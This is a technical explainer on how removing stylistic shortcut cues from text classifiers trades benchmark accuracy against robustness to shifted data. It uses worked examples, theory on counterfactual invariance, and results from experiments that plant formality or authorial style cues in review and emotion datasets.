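# Removing stylistic bias from text classifiers: benchmark accuracy against robustness to new data

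## What stylistic bias is and how its removal is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Developers usually make one by training a language model on texts that people have already labelled. The model learns to use whatever features of those texts help predict the labels, and some of these features, called shortcuts, can have little to do with the task. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces its benchmark of shortcuts with an example from beer reviews, in which casual writing goes with high ratings and formal writing with low ones because the professional critics who write formally are also hard to please. A classifier that has learned this pattern may well label a favourable review negative if it is written formally, for example if it says that a beer "exhibits remarkable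 equilibrium on the palate".

In a beer review, the opinion of the beer is content and the formality of the writing is style. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study of how to detect AI-generated peer reviews, defines content as "What is said?" and style as "How is it being said?" Content is whatever should stay the same when a text is paraphrased or translated. Style includes vocabulary, formality, sentence length, the order of the arguments, and statistical habits such as stock phrases.

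The line between style and content is less clear than the two questions suggest. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark for numerical representations of style, warn that the two are hard to disentangle and may overlap. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, use a working definition of style: distinctive patterns of language use that "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning". They add that linguists usually separate dialect from style because dialect is more closely tied to region and social background, though the survey's definition leaves room for it. Including dialect is practical for classifiers, since a program that marks a message down for its dialect has much the same fault as one that marks a review down for its formality. Some researchers go further and count sentiment as a style,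 but the beer example would not make sense under that definition.

A cue is any feature of a text that helps to predict the label in the training data, whether or not it is relevant to the task. In beer reviews, the word "awesome" and casual phrasing are both cues. Stylistic bias is a classifier's reliance on style when the task concerns something else. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the representation that aims to reduce reliance on a cue. The usual baseline is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, which adjusts the classifier to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that this objective does not distinguish cues that are relevant to the task from those that merely accompany the label. If relying on formality lowers the average error,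 the classifier will learn to rely on it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes such cues as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general".

Dedicated classifiers are still useful despite large chatbots. Many are built on small encoders, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers and don't generate anything. Encoders have millions of parameters, compared with billions for chatbots, and process a text in a single pass. In a small test of finding other texts by the same author, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a specialised encoder ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, while using less than 1/750 of the computation.

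### Aligned and conflicting examples

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on data from another source, or on data whose cues relate to the labels differently. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, define the OOD case as one where the training and test distributions differ, which includes new subject matter, new vocabulary and even new kinds of label. For stylistic bias, the most important change is in the link between style and label. If a classifier was trained on reviews from one beer site, more reviews from that site would make an ID test, while reviews from a site where enthusiasts write long, formal praise would make an OOD test.

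An aligned example is one on which the style cue points to the correct label, and a conflicting example is one on which it points to a wrong label. With the beer reviews, a casual rave and a formal complaint are both aligned, while a formal rave and a casual complaint both conflict. If every text in a test belongs to one group or the other, then

accuracy = a × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − a) × (accuracy on conflicting examples)

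where a is the share of aligned examples in the test. This is only a weighted average, but a lot hangs on the weight. Take two classifiers and freeze them. Classifier A, from ordinary training, gets 95% of aligned examples right and 60% of conflicting ones. Classifier B, after debiasing, gets 88% and 80%. The figures are invented.

| Share of aligned examples (a) | Classifier A (ordinary training) | Classifier B (debiased) |
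|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.5% | 80.8% |

The classifiers are the same in every row, but A scores more than four points higher than B in the top row and more than seventeen points lower in the bottom row. Compared with A, B scores 20 points higher on conflicting examples and 7 points lower on aligned ones, so it scores higher overall whenever a is below 20 / (20 + 7), or about 0.74. In general, the debiased classifier scores higher when a is smaller than its gain on conflicting examples divided by the sum of that gain and its loss on aligned examples.

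Real classifiers show the same crossover. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that, in training, Morgan Freeman was associated with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. (A name is not style, but the arithmetic is the same for any cue.) They then scored each test review with no added name, with a name that agreed with the label, and with one that disagreed. Ordinary training reached 87.0% when the name agreed and 57.4% when it disagreed, while a debiased classifier reached 72.6% and 67.1%. The two would be equally accurate at a = 0.40, so on a test with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting reviews the ordinary classifier would lead by a little over two points. It also led by 75.9% to 71.6% on the reviews with no added name, so the debiased classifier was less accurate even on texts without the planted cue.

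An ID test has the same value of a as the training data, which is high whenever the cue was worth learning. The value varies far more across OOD tests, because researchers choose the mix of agreeing and conflicting examples. Zhou and colleagues use an "anti-test set", which reverses the link between cue and label found in training. In one set-up, Grunenwald and colleagues test only on conflicting examples, so a = 0. The same classifier can therefore score tens of points differently on such a test than on an ordinary held-out set.

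A published average can also include this weighting. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses photographs of birds in which the background is the cue, and 95% of the waterbirds in its training set appear against water. It computes average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the skewed training set. The result is a sensible estimate of performance on more data of the same kind, but it gives almost no information about accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land. Papers on this problem therefore usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one group, beside the average.

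The identity always holds for a given test, but using it to predict accuracy on a new test assumes that the examples inside each group are about as hard as before. The film reviews meet that condition by design, since the same reviews appear with both kinds of name, but natural data may not. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird photographs within the minority groups, and the worst-group accuracy of one debiasing method dropped by about 34.7%. Similarly, a formal rave from a brewer's trade journal and a formal rave from a twelve-year-old are both conflicting examples, but there is no reason to expect the same error rate on the two.

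### When style belongs to the task

Whether a stylistic feature such as formality should be removed depends on the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes this precise with two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature would change the true label, among texts that have both the feature and a given label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among texts that have neither. Both are averaged over contexts because a feature's effect depends on the surrounding words. The word "Titanic" in a film review scores near zero on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, since deleting it can reverse the meaning, but low on sufficiency, since many sentences contain "not" without being negative.

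For topic classification, Grunenwald and colleagues use news articles in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) and assume that an article's content determines its category. A match report rewritten in the prose of a legal contract is still about sport. Formality may well predict the category in a particular collection, for example if the business pages have stricter editors, but it does not determine it. The classifier's prediction should therefore stay the same when only the unwanted cue changes, a property called invariance.

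Exclamation marks are harder to dismiss as irrelevant in emotion detection. Joshi and colleagues give punctuation in a review as an example of an irrelevant feature, which seems fair when the task is to decide whether a reviewer liked a film. But in *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a study of how people read feeling into online messages, a group of readers ruled out anger because a message had no capitals or exclamation marks, and settled on disappointment or resigned sadness. Such markers could also mislead, and readers began to suspect sarcasm when a message had more of them than they expected from the genre. *A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text* (2019) likewise found that stylistic features correlate with the emotion a text evokes, on scales such as how pleasant and how intense it is.

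This kind of style is partly informative, and is closer to "not" than to "Titanic". A classifier that labels every text with an exclamation mark "excited" is biased, but one that ignores exclamation marks loses evidence that a competent human reader uses. The classifier shouldn't be required to be invariant to punctuation, because the correct answer sometimes changes with it, and some of the accuracy lost to debiasing on aligned examples will be a loss of competence. It should weigh the mark together with the words around it, though such a classifier is harder to train and test than one that ignores the mark.

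In authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text, style is instead the target and topic is the unwanted cue. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, note that people might write formally about their careers and informally about their hobbies, so a model can seem to recognise the author when it has only recognised the hobby. They trained models to tell whether two Reddit posts came from the same person, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on randomly drawn different-author pairs scored 0.79 when tested on such pairs. It scored 0.58 when the two authors came from the same conversation and so were probably writing about the same subject. A model trained on same-conversation pairs scored 0.71 on the random pairs and 0.69 on the same-conversation pairs, which is the same crossover as in the table.

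*Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a tighter version, with classifiers trained to tell English translations of the Bible apart. When two translations supplied different passages, subject matter alone could give away the label, and accuracy was 94.9%. The same classifier scored 55.3% on passages that both translations shared, barely better than chance. A classifier trained on shared passages scored 86.7% on shared passages and 87.4% on separate ones. This debiased classifier was therefore 7.5 points less accurate than the first on separate passages, where the shortcut helped, but 31.4 points more accurate on shared ones. Bible translations are an unusually tidy source, since hardly any other text exists in several styles with the same content, and this may partly explain the size of the gap.

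### Where to intervene

Developers can counter a stylistic cue in four ways. They can drop or reweight training examples until the cue no longer predicts the label, for instance until formal praise is as common as casual praise. They can add a penalty to the training objective for relying on the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues do this by splitting the training data into sets where the cue varies in strength and penalising patterns that do not hold equally well in all of them. Developers can also try to erase information about the cue from the representation, the internal list of numbers from which the classifier makes its decision. Joshi and colleagues examine this method alongside data balancing. Finally, developers can leave the trained network alone and correct its predictions afterwards, as *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) does.

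Each of these leaves open when removing a cue reduces accuracy and when an OOD gain is real. The identity doesn't require any loss. A classifier could gain 20 points on conflicting examples, lose none on aligned ones, and so be more accurate on every mix with a < 1, although there are proofs that some loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. An OOD gain can also occur without any reduction in the classifier's dependence on style. If debiasing overshot and reversed a beer-review classifier's old rule, so that formal wording now pushed it towards "positive", the classifier would score very well on a test made only of conflicting examples while depending on style as much as before.

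## What theory says about the cost of removing a cue

The weighted average in the previous section compares two existing classifiers but does not explain why the debiased one should be less accurate on ID data. A small example with two cues shows where such a loss comes from and how to calculate it.

### An example with two cues

Suppose a collection of beer reviews is half positive and half negative, and a classifier has only two cues. The content cue, whether the words describe a good beer or a bad one, indicates the correct label in 80% of reviews. The style cue, casual or formal wording, indicates the correct label in 90% of the training reviews. Among reviews with the same label, the two cues are independent, so multiplication gives the share of each combination.

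| Content cue | Style cue | Share of training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |
| right | wrong | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| wrong | right | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |

The classifier can detect whether the style and content cues agree, but not which one is right. Out of every 100 reviews, the cues agree in 74, and their shared label is correct in 72 of those. In the other 26, style is right in 18 and content in 8. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow style in every review, which gives 90% accuracy. A classifier that ignores style reaches 80%. Removing style lowers accuracy by ten points, the difference between the 18 reviews in which only style is right and the 8 in which only content is right. No training method can avoid this loss, because 90% and 80% are the highest accuracies possible with and without style.

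Suppose style agrees with the label in a share q of a new test set, while content stays as reliable as before. The first classifier then scores q and the second still scores 80%, so removing the style cue improves accuracy when q is below 0.8. Removal can help even when style still predicts the label better than chance. At q = 0.7, for example, the classifier that follows style scores ten points lower than the second.

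Both the ten-point loss and the threshold depend on how the content cue's errors are distributed. Suppose instead that content determines the label in 60% of reviews and gives no information in the other 40%. A content-only classifier that guesses on the unclear reviews again scores 80%. The best classifier uses style only on the unclear reviews and scores 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 96%. Removing style therefore lowers accuracy by 16 points, and it helps only when q is below 0.5. Real reviews are probably closer to this second version, since some are plain and others are hard to read. A developer who knows only how accurate each cue is on its own cannot work out how much removing one will change accuracy.

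Removing a cue can also leave the best possible ID accuracy unchanged. If style had agreed with the label in only 70% of training reviews in the first version, the best rule would have followed content whenever the two disagreed, so ignoring style would not have changed its predictions. Removing a cue lowers the best possible ID accuracy only when using the cue would change the content-based prediction for some texts, and those changes would be right more often than not.

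### A cue that becomes noisier

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a related result for linear regression, where the target y is a number such as a star rating. They offer it as an explanation for patterns among trained networks. Their model has two equations:

y = γ · x_inv + ε_inv

x_spu = y + α × ε_spu

The invariant features x_inv have the same relation to the target in all data. Each spurious feature x_spu is a copy of the target with noise added, and the scale of that noise, α, differs between ID and OOD data. A formality score that tracks ratings closely on one website and loosely on another would be one example. The theorem shows that refitting a model with one more spurious feature lowers the ID loss (the average squared error), but raises the OOD loss if α changes enough.

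The equations in the main text do not match this conclusion. The first equates the new ID loss minus the old one with an expression for the old loss minus the new one, then gives the result as negative. That expression is positive, as the proof in Appendix C correctly shows. The OOD equation has the same reversal and also wrongly uses coefficients refitted to the OOD data. A deployed model keeps the coefficients it learned from ID data, whereas with refitted coefficients an extra feature could never increase the OOD loss.

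Appendix C correctly defines the OOD loss, applying the ID coefficients to OOD data, and splits its change into three terms. The third, Q₃, is positive and grows with the squared difference between the ID and OOD values of α². The OOD loss rises if Q₃ is larger than |Q₁ + Q₂|. The appendix repeats the sign error in Q₁ and Q₂, but the conclusion still holds because the condition uses only the absolute value of their sum.

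The simplest case has one invariant feature with coefficient 1, one spurious feature, and noise terms with variance 1. A model that uses only the invariant feature has a loss of 1 everywhere. If α², the variance of the added noise, is 0.25 in the ID data, adding the spurious feature cuts the ID loss to 0.2. The OOD loss becomes 0.04 + 0.64α², with α now at its OOD value. This exceeds 1 only when α² is above 1.5, so the variance has to grow sixfold before the model would have done better without the cue. At four times the original variance, the OOD loss is 0.68, and the cue still helps.

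### When content is sufficient but data are scarce

In both of these examples, the trustworthy features leave some uncertainty about the target. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removal can lower accuracy even when content determines the target exactly. Khani and Liang study linear regression without noise, in which the unwanted cue s is a function of the content features and so adds no information. Removing s can still lower accuracy because the model is overparameterised. It has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as earlier work found for gradient descent.

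Consider a worked case with two content features, z₁ and z₂, where the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the cue is s = z₁ + kz₂ for some constant k. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without the cue, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With the cue, it can fit the example with a smaller sum of squared weights by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². It then predicts z₁ + s, or 2z₁ + kz₂, for a new text. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so this model is more accurate than the one without the cue whenever k is between 0 and 4. In beer reviews, z₁ might be praise for the taste and z₂ praise for the smell, in a training set where nobody mentions smell. If casual wording goes with both kinds of praise, it gives the model useful information about praise for smell, even though that feature never varied in training.

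The cue can also mislead the model. Suppose there is a third content feature, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The same reasoning then gives an implicit weight of 2 on z₂, which is correct, and −2 on z₃, which has the wrong sign. Removing the cue therefore raises the error on texts that differ mainly in z₂ and lowers it on texts that differ mainly in z₃.

Khani and Liang prove that removing a cue can raise or lower error even when the data are balanced so that the cue doesn't predict the label. In one of their examples, the target is y = z₁ + z₃ and the cue is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with targets 1 and 0. The cue equals 1 in both, so it cannot help to predict the target, yet the fitted model gives it a weight of 1/3. The cue and targets can keep these same values in test data while the effect of removal changes. On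 the test inputs (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), the model with the cue is off by 4/3 and 1/3, and the model without it is off by 1 and 0. On (0, −2, 1, −4) and (1, 3, −1, 4), the model with the cue is exact, and the model without it is off by 1 each time. The effect of removal depends on how the cue relates to all the other features, including those that barely vary in training.

Removing one unwanted cue can also increase reliance on another. In an example with two unwanted cues, removing the second raises the weight on the first from 2/3 to 1. Similarly, a developer who removes formality as a cue could end up with a classifier that depends more on length.

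Khani and Liang also tested removal on about 11,000 Wikipedia comments, each containing one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "black", which served as the unwanted cue. A simple classifier trained on 500 labelled comments detected toxicity with 90.1% accuracy. Replacing the identity terms with a placeholder lowered accuracy to 89.0%. They also measured robust accuracy, which counts a comment as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly whichever identity term appears in it. Removing the terms raised robust accuracy from 74.9% to 89.0%.

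The average loss was small, but accuracy changed much more for some comments. On comments containing "gay", removing the cue lowered accuracy by 40 points for toxic comments and raised it by 19 points for harmless ones. Much of this may be a change in operating point, the balance between missed toxic comments and false alarms, rather than a better ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

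Their remedy is a form of self-training. A first model, which uses the cue, labels many unlabelled texts. A second model, which cannot use the cue, then learns from both the true labels and these generated ones. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled texts, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the worked case it would learn the weights 2 and k directly from content. On the toxic comments it reached 89.6%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy.

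Khani and Liang attribute the rest of the loss to the data, because some comments are toxic about one group but not about another, and some labels are biased, such as a "toxic" label on "username is gay". The two-cue example shows why self-training cannot recover that kind of loss. The first model's labels would follow style, and content would match them in 74% of reviews. A second model limited to content would still do best by following content, and its score would stay at 80%. Self-training therefore works when the cue only helps the model learn from content, but not when the cue holds information that content lacks.

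### Uninformative and invariant

Balancing makes a cue uninformative, meaning that the cue alone does not help predict the label. This differs from invariance, which means that changing the cue does not change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* illustrates the difference with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, in which each sentence is about pizza or sushi and is positive or negative. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability (1 + c)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − c)/4. At c = 0.8, 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label as well as casual wording does in the beer reviews. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment, so the true label is invariant to the word even though the word is informative. Another group of reviewers could easily have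 the opposite taste.

A feature can also be uninformative on its own even when the label depends on it. Suppose positive reviews are evenly split between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Then "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in both classes, but swapping either one for its opposite flips the label.

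The paper responds to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language task. Under that definition, "delicious" would be as suspect as "pizza" in most data, since it would be uninformative only in a perfectly balanced dataset. Debiasing is better aimed at cues that predict the label in the data even though changing them would not change the true label. Finding these cues requires knowledge of the task, because correlations alone do not distinguish them from words like "delicious" that do affect the true label.

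### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance exactly. Let Z be the property that should not matter, such as formality, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Developers rarely have both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that appear in ordinary data. Those consequences depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

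A star rating is a label that causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion before writing. Casual reviews on the beer site contain more praise than formal ones, since both casual wording and praise go with high ratings. A classifier that uses only praise will correctly label more of the casual reviews positive, but its predictions should not differ between casual and formal reviews with the same rating. An invariant classifier's predictions are thus independent of style within each class.

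The causal direction is reversed when the label is a vote on whether a review is helpful, because readers vote after reading the text. Style and label can then be related through a common cause. For instance, people who buy books might both write more cheerfully and vote more generously. In that case, the parts of the text that style does not affect are independent of style, so an invariant classifier's predictions are too. If the link instead arises from how the examples were selected, and is purely spurious, the predictions should again be independent of style within each class.

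Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty added to the training objective, based on the distance between the distributions of predictions for the two values of Z. The marginal penalty measures this distance across all texts, and the conditional penalty measures it separately within each class.

Choosing the wrong penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. In the two-cue example, 90% of casual reviews and 10% of formal ones are positive. Under overall independence, the classifier would have to label the same share r of each group positive. Its error would be at least 0.9 − r on casual reviews and r − 0.1 on formal ones, which add up to 0.8. The two styles are equally common, so average accuracy could not exceed 60%, however good the content cue was. Independence within each class allows the content classifier to keep its 80% accuracy.

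Fairness research includes general versions of this limit, with social groups in place of styles. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that under overall independence, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) bounds the groups' joint error, and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) bounds the combinations of accuracy and invariance that any representation can reach.

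Using both penalties at full strength does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that removing group information both overall and within each class destroys all predictive signal when the groups' shares of positive labels differ. In the beer reviews, if the classifier labels as positive a share u of positive reviews and a share v of negative reviews, whatever their style, then its overall rate of positive predictions is 0.9u + 0.1v for casual reviews and 0.1u + 0.9v for formal ones. Removing group information overall requires these rates to be equal, which happens only if u = v, when the classifier does not distinguish positive reviews from negative ones at all.

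Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support matching the penalty to the causal direction. They added one of two suffixes to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, made the suffix correlate with the rating, then swapped the suffixes in test reviews. The swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, which is correct for ratings, and at best 2.8% with the marginal penalty. In another test, where the label was the product category and the unwanted property was sentiment, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

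### What invariance guarantees when the data change

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant classifier on the training data is also the most accurate invariant classifier on the new data. The causal relations must stay the same while the non-causal link between style and label varies, and each label must be as common in the new data as in the training data. These conditions suffice when the label causes the text. When the text causes the label, the link between style and label must also be purely spurious, and if that link comes from a common cause, the effects of content and of the common cause on the label must be additive.

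The condition on label frequencies matters in practice. Grunenwald and colleagues explain that when the label causes the text, the best prediction for a given text depends on how common each label is, so it can change even if people write exactly as before. Making a classifier invariant to style does not correct for this. In the two-cue example, suppose 95% of the reviews on a new site are positive. A review whose content points to "negative" is then still more likely to be positive, by odds of 19 to 4. The content classifier scores 80% there, while a program that always answers "positive" scores 95%.

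The best invariant classifier is also not always the best choice for unknown data. It discards every part of the text that style affects, including parts that would help everywhere. Suppose that an exclamation mark appears only when a writer is excited and also has an expressive style. The mark then indicates excitement in any collection of texts, but a counterfactually invariant classifier may not use it, because the same excited writer would have left it out in a plainer style. If the mark were the only feature available, the invariant classifier would have to give every text the same answer. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance is the best protection against the worst case when the parts of the text that depend on both style and the label carry no extra information about the label, and no value of the cue fully determines the label.

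The results on product reviews were as expected. An ordinary classifier that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and helpfulness reversed strongly enough. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on in-distribution data but lost much less accuracy as the link changed.

### Independence does not secure invariance

The penalties enforce independence, which follows from invariance but does not guarantee it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how large the gap can be, using a case with only a binary cue and a binary outcome. A version of this case for style is a classifier that labels half of all texts positive if they are formal and negative if they are casual, and does the reverse for the other half. It labels 50% of formal texts and 50% of casual texts positive, so its predictions are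 independent of style. Yet changing the style of any text reverses its label.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on how often a prediction stays the same when the cue changes. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions invariant to the cue are those whose inputs the cue does not affect. If style affects every part of a text, the only invariant classifiers in those models are ones that give every text the same answer.

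Language may be one of the exceptions, because readers can recover the same meaning from a formal and a casual version of a sentence. Veitch and colleagues' results also suggest that the penalties reduce sensitivity in practice, at least for the edits they tried. But a low penalty is not evidence that a classifier ignores style. To check that, a developer has to change the style of individual texts and see whether the predictions change.

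### Which assumptions make the trade-off unavoidable

Removing a style cue necessarily lowers in-distribution (ID) accuracy if content leaves some labels uncertain and style would change the best prediction for enough of them. More training data from the same source cannot prevent this loss, because the content does not provide enough information to determine those labels. If a label is more common in one style than in another, requiring predictions to be independent of style overall lowers ID accuracy even when content fully determines the label.

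In principle, removing a stylistic cue need not reduce ID accuracy when content determines the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies this case, in which the core features predict the training labels perfectly and the spurious ones do not. Earlier work called such problems "perception tasks". The best classifier on ID data then has no need to use style, and debiasing could even improve ID accuracy if ordinary training had produced a classifier that relied on the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows, for one simple model, that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does favour the shortcut.

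Even then, the amount and quality of the data matter. Khani and Liang's losses come from having too few examples to learn the content features, and in their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits the loss shrank as the training set grew. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where more data makes matters worse. In its linear model, a few signal features separate the classes perfectly and the shift affects only irrelevant "nuisance" features, so one classifier could be perfect on both ID and OOD data. But if some training labels are wrong and the model fits every label exactly, it may have to use nuisance features to memorise the mistakes.

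Their theorem applies when the weights on the nuisance features are not too small, the shift opposes those weights on average, and the model's correct decisions are not too confident. The chance of an error on a shifted example is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features in use. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise, so it can raise in-distribution (ID) accuracy while lowering out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In their tests on satellite images with deliberately corrupted labels, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions only among models that had fitted the wrong labels exactly. A developer can avoid this trade-off by cleaning the labels or stopping training earlier.

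How much ID accuracy a classifier loses when a cue is removed depends largely on whether a careful reader could recover the label from content alone. This is nearly true of topic classification, so removing formality should lower accuracy only slightly if the labels are clean and the examples plentiful. Content is not enough to predict beer ratings, because a formal critic can give a lower score than a casual reviewer who offers the same praise. Style therefore provides information about the rating, and a classifier that ignores it loses some ID accuracy.

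## Experiments that plant a style cue in the data

The calculations in the previous section assume that we know how often a style cue is right, for example in 90% of reviews. In natural text nobody knows this, and formality usually varies with subject, author and date. Experimenters can avoid these problems by planting the cue themselves. They insert a word into each text in a labelled dataset, or rewrite the text in a chosen style, and decide how often the cue agrees with the label. They then train a classifier on this data and test it on two sets of texts, one with the same link between cue and label and one where they have reversed or removed the link. The two sets are otherwise much alike, so a large difference in score should come from the planted cue.

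### Rewriting texts as formal or casual, Shakespeare or Hemingway

Zhou and colleagues planted style cues in Yelp reviews rated one to five stars and in short online comments from the GoEmotions dataset labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. Llama2-70b, a large language model, rewrote each text either formally or casually (the register cue), or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway (the author cue). For the Yelp reviews, the chance of a formal version rises by 25 percentage points with each star, from 0% for one star to 100% for five. In the reversed test set, one-star reviews are always formal and five-star reviews never are.

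Register only partly predicts the star rating. A classifier given only the register would be right at most 40% of the time, by predicting five stars for formal reviews and one star for casual ones. The same rule is always wrong on the reversed test.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (a small encoder with 110 million parameters) and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts. Two of these, A2R and causal rationalisation (CR), try to pick out the part of a text that justifies the label and classify from that part alone. The third, AFR, trains BERT until it overfits, finds examples that the overfitted model handles badly, and retrains only the last layer, giving those examples more weight.

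The scores below are macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of that label's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. Macro F1 is the plain average over labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each cell lists the normal score, then the reversed score.

| Model | Yelp, register | Yelp, author | GoEmotions, register | GoEmotions, author |
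|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.612 / 0.397 | 0.605 / 0.271 | 0.805 / 0.313 | 0.642 / 0.192 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.648 / 0.618 | 0.626 / 0.572 | 0.707 / 0.348 | 0.573 / 0.259 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.517 / 0.417 | 0.556 / 0.422 | 0.754 / 0.398 | 0.496 / 0.157 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.646 / 0.395 | 0.515 / 0.432 | 0.735 / 0.421 | 0.569 / 0.202 |
| A2R | 0.511 / 0.191 | 0.489 / 0.127 | 0.509 / 0.220 | 0.393 / 0.077 |
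| CR | 0.516 / 0.413 | 0.496 / 0.280 | 0.582 / 0.397 | 0.485 / 0.253 |
| AFR | 0.604 / 0.405 | 0.598 / 0.282 | 0.792 / 0.302 | 0.616 / 0.190 |

Every model does worse on the reversed test. Llama2-7b comes closest to an exception on the two Yelp cues, where it beats the smaller BERT on both the normal and the reversed test. But it loses 36 points on GoEmotions register. This may be partly because the GoEmotions training set has only 1,619 comments, compared with 4,500 reviews for the Yelp style cues. Larger models are also not always more robust, since Llama2-13b has wider gaps than Llama2-7b on both Yelp cues. All of these models are old, and the largest current ones may behave differently.

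On Yelp register, CR halves BERT's gap between the normal and reversed tests, from 0.215 to 0.103. About six sevenths of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the normal test, where the score falls from 0.612 to 0.516. The reversed score barely changes, from 0.397 to 0.413. The gap alone can mislead, because a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap. On GoEmotions register, the reversed score rises from 0.313 to 0.397, but the normal score falls by much more, from 0.805 to 0.582.

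CR looks better on plain accuracy than on macro F1. Its accuracy on the reversed test rises from 41.5% to 47.8% for Yelp register and from 30.2% to 64.1% for GoEmotions register, while normal accuracy falls by 7 and 15 points respectively. For the GoEmotions author cue, reversed accuracy rises from 18.7% to 54.7% and normal accuracy hardly changes. CR probably does worse on macro F1 because it rarely predicts some labels. On GoEmotions register, its reversed accuracy is 64.1% but its macro F1 is only 0.397, so most of its correct answers must come from a few emotions. CR does seem to rely less on register than BERT does, but it helps much less with the labels it rarely predicts than the accuracy figures suggest.

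The failures of the other two methods, A2R and AFR, are easier to explain. A2R selects whole sentences. It almost eliminated the effect of a different planted cue, an opening sentence that named the country or city where the writer was, leaving a gap of just 0.004 on Yelp. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it could identify that sentence and leave it out. Every sentence of a formal review is formal, so leaving sentences out doesn't help, and A2R's reversed score on Yelp register is about half of BERT's. AFR hardly changes BERT's scores because it needs conflicting examples to give more weight to, and the training data contain no formal one-star or casual five-star reviews.

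Changing the data worked better than any of this. Zhou and colleagues also trained BERT on data with a weaker cue, multiplying each chance of a formal version by 0.6, so that 40% of five-star reviews were casual. They left the cue at full strength in the test sets. Reversed accuracy on Yelp register rose from 41.5% to 55.4%, while accuracy on the normal test fell by 1.3 points. On GoEmotions, reversed accuracy rose from 30.2% to 70.0%, and normal accuracy fell by 6.5 points. One-star reviews were still never formal, so even exceptions in one direction were enough to make a large difference. A developer can do this only where such exceptions exist or someone can write them.

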